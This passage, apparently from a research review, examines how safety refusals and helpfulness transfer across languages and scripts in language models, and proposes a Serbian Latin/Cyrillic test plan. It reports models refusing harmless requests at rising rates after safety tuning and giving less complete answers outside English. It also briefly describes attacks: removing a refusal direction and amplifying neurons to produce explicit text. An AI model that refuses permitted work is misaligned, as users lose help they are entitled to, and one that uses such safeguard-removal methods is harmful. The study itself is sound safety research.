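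One experiment comes close to the design with refusals in form A only. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, trained two models from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base on 60,000 ordinary instructions, spread evenly over six languages. One model also received 20,000 safety examples, all in English, and the other received 20,000 more ordinary instructions in the six languages. A judge model compared their answers to harmless requests, many of which sounded dangerous. It preferred the model without safety training 57.9% of the time in English, but only 41.6% on average in four other languages.

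The safety examples therefore made answers less helpful mainly in English, as we would expect if the model had linked caution to English. But the comparison covers only harmless requests and has no version with safety examples in all six languages. The base model's greater familiarity with English could also explain the result.

### Comparing the options

The table sets the evidence from earlier sections beside the results on alignment examples.

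| Option | Evidence | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal form ratio | Poor: equal clones stayed separate even in a 7-billion-parameter model | More text in the rare form, which may not exist | Topics and behaviours can stay split |
| One dominant form | Mixed: more sharing between clones in small models, little between English and French | Low, since most collections are already uneven | Too little text to understand the rare form well |
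| Content balance | Good in tiny models, untested in large ones | Labelling and selecting documents by topic | Loss of real differences between communities |
| Coherent switching | Strong for sentence matching, weaker for task transfer, unknown for refusals | A capable model must rewrite many documents | Poor substitutions can damage the rarer language |
| Paired text | Strong for translation, weak for other kinds of sharing | Translation, and repeated content | The model may translate well but keep separate copies |
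| Shared tokens | Strong between clones and in small bilingual models | Low, but developers must choose the tokeniser before pretraining | Tokens that mean different things in each form help less |
| Alignment examples in rare forms | Strong for refusals in most models | Translation and checking by native speakers | More refusals of harmless requests |

Only the last option has been tested on refusals. The evidence for the others comes from sentence retrieval, prediction, factual recall and ordinary language tasks, and success on one often did not carry over to another. Alignment examples can also improve a finished model, whereas most of the other options require new pretraining. For a developer with a finished model, the best-supported choice is crossed examples in every form that users are known to write.

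Their weakness is that developers need new examples for each behaviour and perhaps for each distant form. A pretraining choice that unified the forms could help every later behaviour. Shared tokens with matching meanings look like the most promising pretraining option for the effort they take. Coherent switching is worth testing for forms with few tokens in common, because Rooryck and colleagues found its largest benefit between English and Chinese. Paired text is harder to justify because Howe and Wingate needed so much of it.

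Some methods reduce the work of preparing multilingual alignment examples. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains on existing requests in ten languages and needs no example answers, although professional translators and proofreaders had prepared the requests.

### Unnecessary refusals and other side effects

Refusals of harmless requests can spread across languages too. When Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo, the share of harmless requests it refused across languages rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. DPO then lowered the rate to 19.8%. In English, the rate stayed at about 10% throughout, so an English-only test would have missed the change. The rate also rose in languages with no training examples, such as Icelandic, where it went from 0.8% to 28.7%.

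These rates are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. The increase also isn't inevitable. Apertus's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 10.3% to 6.3%, and 91% of the pairs in its DPO stage rewarded a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal.

Safety training can also make answers less useful without causing a refusal. Yoon and colleagues compared released models with copies that had the refusal direction removed, using harmless requests that sound dangerous. The judge preferred the altered copy more often outside English than in English, by 19.3 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 10.9 for Qwen2.5. Outright refusals explained only part of this difference, and the unaltered models often gave less practical or less complete answers. On everyday requests, the difference shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and disappeared for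 Qwen2.5.

Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, with a smaller loss outside English. Yoon and colleagues suggest that its safeguards often fail to activate in other languages. Their figures make this doubtful, because the model gave unsafe answers to 3.5% to 10.2% of harmful requests in the other languages, compared with 6.7% in English.

Treating all forms alike can also erase differences that users need. Han and colleagues found this with questions about local customs, and a similar problem occurs with refusals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest open model that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, but it almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the request. Someone writing casual romanised Hindi would probably want a refusal in that form, with an explanation.

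Harmful requests also differ between communities. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic phrases in some requests with local groups, institutions and events, keeping the rest of the wording fixed. The local and generic versions succeeded about equally often, but the sets of harmful behaviours they elicited had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.40 to 0.45. A model trained and tested only on translated requests could therefore have many failures its developers never see.

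Unwanted behaviour can carry across forms in the same way as refusals. When Li, Yong and Bach increased the activity of four neurons in mGPT, the model produced sexually explicit text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish from innocuous prompts beginning "I want to". Removing the refusal direction from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model made attacks succeed more often in all 12 languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested. The more a model unifies its forms, the more likely a mistake in later training or a deliberate attack is to affect them all.

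### A test plan

A useful test would measure comprehension, unification and behaviour separately, because the remedy for a missing refusal depends on which of the three is weak.

| Comprehension in form B | Unification with form A | Refusals in form B | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low or high | Low or high | More ordinary text in form B, then test again |
| High | Low | Low | Link the forms in pretraining, or add alignment examples in form B |
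| High | High | Low | Crossed alignment examples in both forms |
| High | Low | High | Test new topics, since the model may have learned form B separately |

Researchers could test this with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. They could pretrain one model in which the scripts share tokens for digits, punctuation and some common words, and another in which they share no tokens. After checking that the first model unifies the scripts more than the second, they could train copies of each on the four 20,000-example designs above, with Latin script as form A. If refusals carry over because the model unifies the scripts, training on refusals only in Latin script should make the first model refuse in Cyrillic too, but should mostly fail to do so for the second. Crossed examples should help the second model more than the first.

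Each test set could contain 500 harmful requests and 500 similarly worded harmless ones, in both scripts. Researchers would test comprehension by having the model choose the correct summary of each request from four options. They would measure unification with sentence retrieval at several layers and the unification score of Blum and colleagues. To assess behaviour, they would count refusals, harmful answers, unusable answers and replies in the wrong script. With 500 requests, a measured refusal rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points.

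Researchers should keep one form out of the alignment data entirely, to test whether aligned behaviour carries over to it. Serbian typed without accent marks, as in *Dete cita knjigu*, is a realistic choice, but it is so close to standard Latin script that success would be weak evidence about more distant forms. In a multilingual test, researchers should hold out whole groups of related languages, so that a model tested on Bosnian has not had alignment training in Croatian.

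Finally, each comparison should change only one property of the data. Researchers could test the effect of the number of forms by spreading the same 20,000 examples over one, two, four or twelve forms, and the effect of the amount of data by keeping the forms fixed and varying the total number of examples. Each condition needs several runs with different random seeds, because researchers can't tell from a single run whether a jump like the one in Polish came from the data or from chance.
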